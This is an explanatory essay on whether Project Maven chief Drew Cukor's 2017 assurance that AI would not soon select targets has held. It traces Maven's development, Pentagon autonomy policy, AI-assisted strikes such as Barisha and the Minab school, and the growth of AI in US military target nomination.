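# Drew Cukor's 2017 assurance that AI "will not be selecting a target" any time soon

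## What Cukor said in 2017 and what Project Maven then did

In July 2017 Drew Cukor, a colonel in the US Marine Corps, told a conference in Washington that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon." He added, "What AI will do is compliment the human operator." Cukor was then chief of Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun three months earlier to put machine learning to military use, starting with drone video. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book on the programme, Manson (2026) reports that every branch of the US military now uses the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of the project and develops targets with the help of AI. Whether Cukor's assurance has held depends partly on what that software does, and at least as much on what "selecting a target" means.

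### The talk and the quotation

The quotation, including its misspelling, comes from *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, a story the Department of Defense's news service published on July 21. Cukor was speaking at the Defense One Tech Summit, a conference run by a trade publication on military affairs. The summit took place at the Newseum in Washington on July 13, according to The American Legion's *Defense One holds second annual technology summit* (2017). So it is imprecise to say that Cukor "told Defense One" this. He spoke on stage with Marcus Weisgerber, one of the publication's editors, but Defense One's own report of the session, *How Will The Pentagon Create Its AIs?* (2017), does not include the sentence.

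The square brackets in the quotation mark words that the department's writer supplied, so the limit to combat may be the writer's interpretation of what Cukor said. The ellipsis marks words the writer cut between "target" and "any time soon". Defense One streamed the summit and kept a "Watch Now" link on the event page, but no playable recording or transcript of the session has surfaced, so the omitted words are unknown. "Compliment" is clearly a misspelling of "complement", which the same story spells correctly in another quotation from Cukor. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* later repeated the sentence and corrected the spelling without noting the change.

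Defense One's report contains a statement close to the disputed sentence. Cukor said that AI would come to collect and sort intelligence, alert troops and their leaders, and advise them on courses of action. Asked about targeting and trigger-pulling, he replied that there would be another debate once the discussion reached decision-making, "but we're not anywhere near that now." This may be a different reporter's record of the same answer, or it may come from a separate moment in the session. Either way, it supports the general sense of the department's version.

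It also makes the remark look more like a forecast than a pledge. In the department's story, the sentence comes right after Cukor's observation that many tasks were not ready for AI and many were, including computer vision, which is software that learns from labelled images to find and classify objects in pictures or video. Selecting a target was his example of a task that was not ready. He gave no date, and he did not say the Pentagon would refuse to give the task to AI if the technology improved.

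Other parts of the talk don't fit easily with the usual description of early Maven as algorithms that only sifted video. Cukor said people and computers would work together to "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". That could mean no more than better use of the cameras on armed drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, but it does mean the software would help weapon systems as well as analysts. He also said "We are in an AI arms race", but he was describing a race among the big internet companies, with the Pentagon as a customer trying to keep up.

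Cukor's superior, Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who was Maven's director, had been more explicit. In a May 2017 interview for Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*, he listed possible later uses of the technology, and "for targeting" came second, after intelligence. Manson has since reported that Cukor and his backers had such aims from the outset. Cukor's assurance ruled out only the selection of targets by AI, and only for the time being, so it still allowed AI to do nearly everything that leads up to that selection.

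### How Maven worked in 2017

According to Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Cukor had the idea of running AI on drone footage, and Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This convinced Work, who signed a memo in April 2017 setting up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, Maven's formal name.

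Work gave the team a backlog of drone video to deal with. The Pentagon had spent well over a decade buying drones with high-resolution cameras, and its analysts could not keep up with the footage. About 95 percent of the video then came from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, Government Executive reported, and some 60 percent of battlefield footage showed nothing of interest because the aircraft was in transit. Analysts worked in teams of three, watched the screen for unusual activity and typed what they saw into a spreadsheet. Shanahan said chores of this kind took up 80 percent of their time. Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team working around the clock could review only a fraction of what one drone's sensors recorded, and that nobody ever looked at most of it.

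Allen also explains that the Pentagon started here because outside experts had advised it to find a narrow problem with a great deal of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Counting cars in drone footage fit that description. But Allen saw that only the counting was low-stakes, since the military can use the same video to judge whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore open to attack.

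Work's plan had three phases of 90 days each: get the tools for labelling data, get the hardware and software, then put the result into existing intelligence projects. Labelling came first because such software learns from labelled examples. People mark the trucks in a large number of images, and the training process adjusts the model until it finds the features that the marked trucks share. According to Allen, Maven's team had people label more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. The images had to be varied because the same vehicle looks different from another altitude or angle, or through a poorer camera.

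Cukor told the summit that the model would need to recognise 38 classes of object, chosen with ISIS in mind. The distinctions could be fine. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Will Help Hunt Daesh By December*, another report of the talk, noted that a self-driving car only has to avoid hitting the pickup in front of it, while a military system has to tell a civilian pickup from one with a machine gun in the bed. The algorithm was about 75 lines of Python code, by Cukor's description, inside a much larger body of existing software and hardware.

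The model examined the video and marked on the screen whatever it classified as a person, a vehicle or a building. An analyst then judged whether the mark was right and whether the object mattered. This was how AI was meant to complement the operator in 2017. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do twice as much work as before, and possibly three times as much.

### The first fielding

Maven met its deadline of putting an algorithm into a combat zone by the end of the year. Accounts differ on where this happened and how it went.

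Public accounts at the time described a success in the Middle East. *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Kummer, 2017) described analysts at an undisclosed location there using the software on video from a ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. Little more than a week in, after several updates, its accuracy had risen to about 80 percent. That same month, Allen wrote of strong praise from military intelligence users.

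Manson later reported that Maven was first fielded at Baledogle, a base in Somalia. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and partly because someone on Maven already knew a commander in the country. Her account is consistent with OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), in which Shanahan said in late 2017 that the first algorithms would go to special operations units in Africa within three weeks, with versions for the larger MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones to follow in the spring. On this evidence, Africa was the planned starting point, though there may well have been an early trial in the Middle East too.

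The software did badly there. It treated each video frame as a separate picture and might recognise an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so its marks flickered on and off. It also flagged everything it could, whether or not anyone wanted it flagged. The analysts found this distracting. Kraus writes that the special operators judged the software useless and disconnected it.

Maven then sent someone familiar with drone analysts' work to sit with them and persuade them to try again. Some changes were to the display, where a solid blob over a figure could hide an object on the person's shoulder, possibly a weapon, while an outlined box left it visible. During a live raid, the software eventually detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Even so, according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong.

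That figure is hard to reconcile with 80 percent accuracy, but the two may measure different things. A detector that flags nearly everything can find most of the real objects in view even though most of its flags are wrong. Neither account defines its measure, and the 80 percent comes from a trial that lasted days, when the programme had strong reason to publicise good results. Manson's account of the first months is more believable because it describes specific faults and a specific reaction from the people who had to use the system.

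Cukor was right on the facts of 2017. The software could not select anyone as a target, because its users could unplug it, and did. In the raid, the people watching the screen still had to decide what to do about the figure in the bushes, but they would not have faced that decision without the algorithm.

### What "selecting a target" means in Pentagon policy

Militaries divide an attack into steps, together called the targeting process or kill chain. A common US version has six: forces find a possible target, fix its location, track it, decide whether and how to attack it (the step called "target"), engage it, and assess the result. In 2017, Maven worked on the first step and, when the marks held steady, helped a little with the next two. In the strict sense, target selection is the decision in the fourth step to attack a particular target. In a looser sense, it covers anything earlier that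 narrows the set of possible targets, including the software's selection of which objects to mark.

The Pentagon's vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists versions dated November 2012, May 2017 and January 2023, so the May 2017 version was current when Cukor spoke. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, found that the 2023 version did not radically change the original.

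The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The last two words carry most of the weight. Spotting a truck is identification of a sort, but picking out that truck as the one to hit is identification for engagement. Three further definitions build on this one:

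- An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and able to override it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, so an operator who sends a weapon to destroy any tank of a given type has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

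A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. By this standard, a machine could handle every stage of an attack except that decision and Cukor's sentence would still be true. The directive does not specify how much thought the operator must give the decision or how long it should take.

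The directive also does not require a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each strike. It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Manson told Hendrix that military leaders often promise there will always be a human in the loop, but that this is not department policy and the actual wording implies something closer to supervision. The directive's details support her reading. It permits autonomous weapons, though in most cases three senior officials must approve them before formal development and three must approve them again before fielding. It waives that review for some defensive systems, including supervised weapons that protect a base or a crewed ship from a sudden barrage by firing on incoming objects without separate approval for each shot.

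These definitions remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July 2026 for an update, saying that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's scope also makes it hard to judge Cukor's words against it. It covers weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A detector running on footage from an unarmed ScanEagle is therefore outside its scope. A program that only lists targets for an officer to approve is also outside it on a plain reading, no matter how much of the choosing the program has done.

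## Whether the assurance was sound or misleading

Under the Pentagon's definition, software can find, track and rank targets without selecting any of them. The argument that Cukor's assurance was sound depends heavily on that distinction. Critics object that this definition leaves out much of what determines who gets attacked, and that the people behind Maven wanted AI in targeting from the start.

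### The case that it was sound

As a forecast, Cukor's assurance held up well for several years. Maven's algorithms were too unreliable for any sensible commander to let them choose what to attack. Manson told The Wire China that even once they worked acceptably in the desert, their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were unfamiliar. In Ukraine in 2022, five years after Cukor spoke, they could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow, until contractors retrained them on new satellite images.

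Defenders can also point out that a person still decides. Manson, who is no apologist for the programme, told Hendrix that the commander makes the final decision to strike and is responsible for it. Kraus distinguishes Maven, which keeps a human in the loop, from weapons that choose targets and fire on their own. A 2026 opinion piece in Global Security Review goes further and calls it a misunderstanding to think that people approve AI-suggested strikes in seconds without meaningful review.

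*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one of the safeguards, which lets users check the labels that Maven's AI has attached to objects. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour or judgment. But the paper relies partly on unpublished documentation from Palantir, the system's main builder, and the presence of a button for checking labels doesn't show how carefully people check them.

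Palantir's description of its software is close to Cukor's idea of AI complementing the operator. In a clip in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compares the software to an "Iron Man suit" for service members. There is still a person inside the suit who can answer for what happens. Some people have told Manson that Maven could even improve accountability, because every piece of data carries a tag that investigators can follow afterwards.

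Cukor still talks about people and machines working together. In *Drew Cukor*, a podcast episode about competition with China, he told Faggella that the country that most completely combines the two will lead the others. But he also told Manson that the problem with war had always been the humans: "They're materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired."

He has also become less certain about where the machine's role should stop. In March 2026, weeks into the US war with Iran and after the strike on a school in Minab, he told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, that there would be "an adjudication, a review". He then asked, "Where does the human belong in this process?" He had answered that question for the near term in 2017, but by 2026 he was treating it as open. He also told Manson that the technology had "dark parts", and wondered whether Americans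 were its best custodians.

### What Cukor and his backers intended

The charge of bad faith comes mostly from Manson's reporting. She writes that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. She told Hendrix that people said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but she believes she can show quite robustly that targeting was the intention.

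Even in internal Pentagon discussions, the word "targeting" was absent for several years, according to Manson's interview with The Wire China, though founders of the project told her they always had it in mind. AI targeting was controversial and untested. It was also bureaucratically difficult, because Maven had begun as an intelligence programme and targeting belongs to operations. The founders did not want Maven to fail before it had properly started.

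Robert Work, who signed the memo creating Maven, told Manson that for him AI was always a route to autonomy, and he distinguished two kinds:

- Autonomy "at rest" is a digital system that finds targets and pairs them with weapons. Manson says the Maven Smart System has essentially become this. People still act at several stages, though in principle the military could automate those too.
- Autonomy "on the move" means machines crossing the front line ahead of soldiers, including drones in the air, on the water and under it that communicate with one another and pursue targets.

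A drone that finds and attacks a target by itself would be selecting it even in the strictest sense, so Work's long-term aim included what Cukor said was not coming soon. Maven was part of this effort early on. Manson told Hendrix that the team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones, and maybe even on missiles.

Still, the charge fits Cukor less well than it fits the programme. Manson attributes the flat denial to unnamed "people", and Cukor's own sentence was much narrower. Shanahan had already publicly named targeting as a possible later use, so anyone who followed the defence trade press could have learned this.

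Cukor's best reply is that he expected the change to be slow. He told Manson he had always thought it would take twenty years for the US military to change its bureaucracy and culture and embrace AI. If he expected that to take until 2037, he could have been sincere both about his long-term aim and in saying in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon.

But the twenty years refer to remaking a whole institution, and his plans for targeting were much nearer. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that Cukor wanted Google to build a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map on which a user could click a white dot to get a coordinate and then target it. Google won its Maven contract in September 2017, about two months after the summit. Cukor also pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars, because he thought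 that was the only way to improve them and build trust in them. The software's immaturity was therefore not going to keep it out of targeting for long.

None of this makes his sentence false, since a person would still click the dot. But it suggests he expected AI to help people pick targets well before 2037, and the published reports of his talk do not show him saying so. The twenty-year estimate is weak evidence of what he believed in July 2017, because he gave it to Manson years later, after leaving the Marines.

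### The assurances of 2018

The gap between Maven's purpose and officials' descriptions of it became a public issue in March 2018, when Gizmodo reported Google's involvement. Google had taken the work through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept (2018) found that executives had played down the work as a $9 million contract while the company expected it to grow far larger. According to Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Google's spokespeople also said that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

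More than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and by May nearly a dozen had resigned. On June 1 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Within a week it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment less than seven years later.

Academics backed the protesters with an open letter. Peter Asaro of The New School, who co-wrote it, told the World Socialist Website (2018) that Maven would not need much adjustment to become a target recognition system on an armed drone, without meaningful human control. Manson's reporting on drones confirms that he was right about where Maven was heading, but he underestimated how hard the engineering would be. Manson told Bateman in 2026 that automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded, and that an attempt to adapt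 Maven's algorithms to find Chinese warships had partly failed.

Military officials answered the protest by talking about the people in the process and the lives AI could save. C4ISRNET reported that Gen. Mike Holmes, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, dismissed fears of machines hunting humans as beyond premature. Capt. Sean Heritage, from the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, said Maven was "focused on minimizing collateral damage on the battlefield." Heritage conceded more than Google did. Software can reduce collateral damage only if it affects what forces strike, so he was describing a role in targeting, though a benign one.

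*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) tested the claim about saving lives and found no evidence for it. The investigation, which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars, looked at Somalia, where US strikes and civilian deaths both rose after Maven arrived in December 2017. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, and policy changes also contributed, according to Bureau of AI's summary of the findings, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. Suchman describes one such change. In March 2017 the US government declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities", which exempted strikes there from rules meant to prevent civilian casualties.

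### How finding a target shapes the choice

Critics have a further argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. They say a commander can choose only among the targets he knows about, so software that finds targets affects his choice even if it never selects one itself.

Shabibi gives an example from the October 2019 raid on ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home from an olive press, lost his right arm, and the two friends with him died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

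In the directive's terms, the commander selected that vehicle, but he might never have considered it without Maven. The military has not made public what the software displayed or what else the commander knew, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the error came from the detection and how much from his reading of it. For the same reason, the promise of better accountability has not helped here.

Suchman explains why better software may not prevent such errors. She argues that claims about accuracy confuse whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target was correctly identified as someone who may lawfully be attacked. A missile can hit exactly where its operator aimed and kill the wrong person. For a nuclear missile aimed at a known military base, accuracy mostly meant arriving at the right place. In counterterrorism, the enemy wears no uniform, and analysts infer who is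 hostile from behaviour, movements and associations, an inference that more precise weapons do not improve.

She supports this with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau identified 52, or 1.6 percent, as high-value targets. It classed 2,565, more than three-quarters, as "other". These deaths came before Maven, so they are not evidence of harm from AI, but they show how uncertain target identification already was when the Pentagon decided to automate part of the work.

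Writing about Maven, Suchman asks what would make a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck" and who set the categories that the software learned. Manson told Democracy Now! that the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but that Microsoft, which worked on the algorithms in the early years, found finer distinctions too hard and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. Even a detector that marked a "person" correctly every time would not help an officer decide whether that person was a lawful target.

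A defender of the assurance could accept nearly all of this. People chose the categories, and people misjudged targets in Pakistan without Maven, so Suchman's argument can be read as criticizing human selection as much as machines. But it weakens the reassurance in Cukor's second sentence. If the operator's way of identifying enemies is faulty, software that complements the operator lets him apply that method to more people, and faster.

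### How writers have used the quotation

Few people have quoted the sentence, though it would help either side's case. C4ISRNET quoted it in a July 2018 article about the Google protest, as background on what Maven was for, and did not accuse Cukor of misleading anyone. No later verbatim quotation is known, apart from copies of that article.

Scholars have cited the Defense Department story that contains Cukor's sentence, but for other facts. Suchman cites it for the 38 classes of object. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites it for Maven's aim of detecting military objects with computer vision. Critics attack Cukor's sentence less often than the general assurances that Maven was not about targeting or that a human will always decide. Some of their criticism therefore doesn't apply to Cukor, because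 he promised less than that.

### Where the two sides part

Defenders read "selecting" strictly. Others who know the subject use the word more loosely, and not all of them are critics. Manson told Democracy Now! that AI offers ways of "identifying and selecting targets". Task & Purpose reports that retired Gen. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI as part of target selection.

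Cukor put no date on "any time soon". By September 2024, according to Hvylya, the head of the agency then running Maven was publicly calling Maven his "marquee targeting program of record". The phrase can look fair because seven years is a long time in AI, or evasive because it is a short time in military procurement.

The two sides disagree as much about whether intent matters as about what it was. A defender can accept everything Manson found, because wanting AI to select targets eventually does not disprove a prediction that it would not happen soon. Critics answer that the public needed to know what the programme was for as well as what its software could do that summer.

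The hardest disagreement is over whether human approval is a real decision. Kraus recounts how one officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, or it could be an experienced officer confirming easy cases. Sankar has claimed that in the Iran campaign one person did the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working twelve hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. This is a vendor's boast about planning, and other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards. But it shows why critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned of targeting that outpaces human checking, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Manson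 told Hendrix that to settle the matter, the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

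## How much of target selection US military AI now does

In the summer of 2020, an AI program scanned satellite images during an Army exercise in North Carolina and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Within three years of Cukor's talk, software was proposing specific targets in training, and the Maven Smart System now does so in war.

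### One target through the Maven Smart System

The table shows how the system handles a hypothetical missile launcher that appears in satellite imagery. It draws on descriptions from CSIS, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
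| Data feeds | Combines imagery, radar, intercepted communications and other sources on one map | Reads the map instead of consulting several separate systems |
| Detection | Finds the launcher, labels it and draws a yellow box around it | Reviews the label |
| Nomination | Can suggest the launcher as a target or add it to a list of missile batteries | Picks it from the screen or the list |
| Ranking | Orders the list by strategic importance | Sets the criteria |
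| Pairing with a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, and suggests munitions | Compares the options and chooses one |
| Approval | Displays the supporting information | Decides to attack and orders the strike |
| Strike | Passes the order to the unit | Carries out the attack |
| Damage assessment | Shows the result, processes damage reports and can produce a new target list | Decides whether to strike again |

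Whether AI now "selects" targets depends mostly on whether the tasks in the nomination and ranking rows count as selection. In the strict sense used in Pentagon policy, the person who approves the strike selects the target, but in a looser sense the software has done much of the selecting before that person considers the launcher.

Drawing on reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson told Hendrix that people had acted at six points in the decision cycle. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at one a person was becoming merely a supervisor. That left two or three points fully to people, depending on whether the supervised point is counted among the three where computers were replacing them. People still made the final decision to strike.

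Cukor defends the change by arguing that people used to spend their time on the wrong work. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, he said that before these tools, staff spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Automation could therefore leave more time for judgment, but the military can also use the time saved to cut staff or strike more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

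### What language models added

Computer vision produces more detections than people can easily follow. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that large language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. The models can also answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, help interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action.

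The model in Maven during the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list enemy radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, rank them, and get new lists after a strike, all within minutes. Accounts of Claude's part differ. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both could be true if Claude assembled lists from existing detections and records, which would still affect which targets a commander saw first.

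Shortly before the war began, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

### Scale and speed

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that the US could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. These are figures for capacity, and they come from an agency that helped build the system.

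The war in Ukraine was Maven's first large test. By May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukrainian forces possible Russian targets, each with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans called these "points of interest" to avoid suggesting that they had entered the war. Kraus reports that, with Maven's help, they sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

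In 2026 the US itself hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, or roughly one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, it hit more than 13,000 in 38 days. That average of about 340 a day is far below the claimed capacity of 5,000, so the supply of targets does not seem to have limited the campaign.

These intervals don't measure how long someone had to check each target, because many people can review targets at once. If a hundred teams split 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each team would have nearly two and a half hours per target. Much of the work also came earlier. Albergotti explains that the US has compiled lists of fixed targets over decades, with military lawyers scrutinizing them, and that reviewers normally look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

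No one outside the military knows how many of the targets came from AI. Albergotti's sources said AI mainly helps find unknown or moving targets, while many Iranian sites were fixed and already on file. Manson cautioned Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI", although US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

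The public accuracy figures are older than the war. Manson first reported them in February 2024, in the Bloomberg article that describes the tank exercise. In one comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. The software has changed since then, so the figures cannot show how well it performed in Iran. They do point to a limit on human review, because an analyst can correct a wrong label on the screen but is less likely to notice an object the software failed to mark.

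### Barisha and Somalia

In the 2019 strike at Barisha in Syria, Maven's software found the vehicle and a commander approved the attack, which is consistent with the table. But Maven's part became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so for seven years nobody outside the military could have used the case to test Cukor's assurance. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military still keeps secret how many strikes in Iraq and Syria the algorithms assisted.

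In the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, Airwars counted 64 strikes there attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it counted 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures from the Airwars investigation with The Intercept. By these figures, the minimum number of civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

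Until March 2017, when parts of Somalia were designated an area of active hostilities, US forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Trump administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Experts cited by The Intercept (2019) thought relaxed standards might help explain civilian deaths.

The dates also complicate the comparison. The designation came nine months before Maven, so the period before Maven includes some strikes under the looser rules. The period after it also includes time when operators had disconnected the software. The figures therefore do not support the claim that AI made strikes safer for civilians, but they cannot show that it made them more dangerous.

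### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the US and reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, though other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

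Early reporting blamed people for the strike. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed it to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources said analysts had missed visible changes at the site and publicly available information about the school.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September investigation, but its headline overstates what investigators found. US databases still listed the site as military, although a wall seems to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. People maintained these records, which had been wrong for years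 when the war began.

But Bloomberg's sources also said that Maven included the school site among the targets it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. This is a less familiar form of automation bias, in which staff accepted the software's answer and also assumed it had carried out a check that it had not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

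The military had years to correct the record, so speed cannot explain the error, though it may explain why nobody caught it at the end. The order for a large assault came only in the last days of February, and Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist assessed the site.

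CNN's sources said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development platform contained alerts about it. The New Arab relays their account in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The account doesn't fit easily with Bloomberg's story of staff relying on a flag that never came, unless the two concern different software or different kinds of warning. If CNN's sources are right, people had a chance to check and chose not to.

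Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April and that officials then delayed them for further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned not to publish them until after the November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on October 23, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with his belief.

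In response to the Minab school strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir has added tools to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target and for errors that human reviewers missed. These tools could prevent a similar strike. But software now helps decide which targets to remove from the list as well as which to add, and staff could come to rely on the new checks as they relied on the old recommendations.

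### Weapons that can select targets themselves

On the public evidence, a person still approved the strikes at Barisha and Minab, so neither strictly contradicts Cukor's assurance. A weapon that needs no such approval could contradict it. Manson reports that at least two highly secretive US systems, one in the air and one in the water, have AI targeting installed and could find, select and kill targets on their own. Kraus mentions work on a drone that selects and fires at maritime targets, and this drone may be one of those systems.

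The two secret systems are meant for defending Taiwan, where China might jam the link between a drone and its operator. There has been no war over Taiwan, and Manson describes what the systems could do, not attacks they have made. They are evidence that the US has the capability Cukor said was not coming any time soon, but not that the US has used it in combat.

It makes sense that these weapons would appear at sea first. People told Manson that a missed shot there lands in the water rather than hitting civilians as it would in a city, and that the US would probably accept more risk in a major war. At sea, however, spray on the lens sometimes interrupted the tracking of a ship during work to adapt Maven's algorithms to drone boats.

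The Pentagon is paying for more of this. Its latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, Kraus writes, and in 2026 it launched a prize contest for drone swarms that people control by voice. The Maven Smart System has also spread, replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

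International rules may not cover Maven even if governments agree on new ones. In November 2026, states at a UN conference on conventional weapons were deciding whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny notes that the definition before them covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so it would leave out software that identifies targets for people to attack. But Gen. Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson's description of Maven as a weapons system and told her that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated."

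## AI-assisted targeting in other militaries

Other militaries' practices show how soon AI took on parts of target selection, and critics of military AI cite them as evidence of this. These practices cannot prove Cukor's forecast wrong, because he spoke for an American programme. The main case is Israel, whose military was using machine learning to identify suspected militants in Gaza by May 2021, less than four years after Cukor's talk.

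### How the Gospel and Lavender work

The Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender rates people as suspected militants. The Israeli military has said little about either system. Most of the detail comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two progressive Israeli news sites that reported on the Gospel in November 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024.

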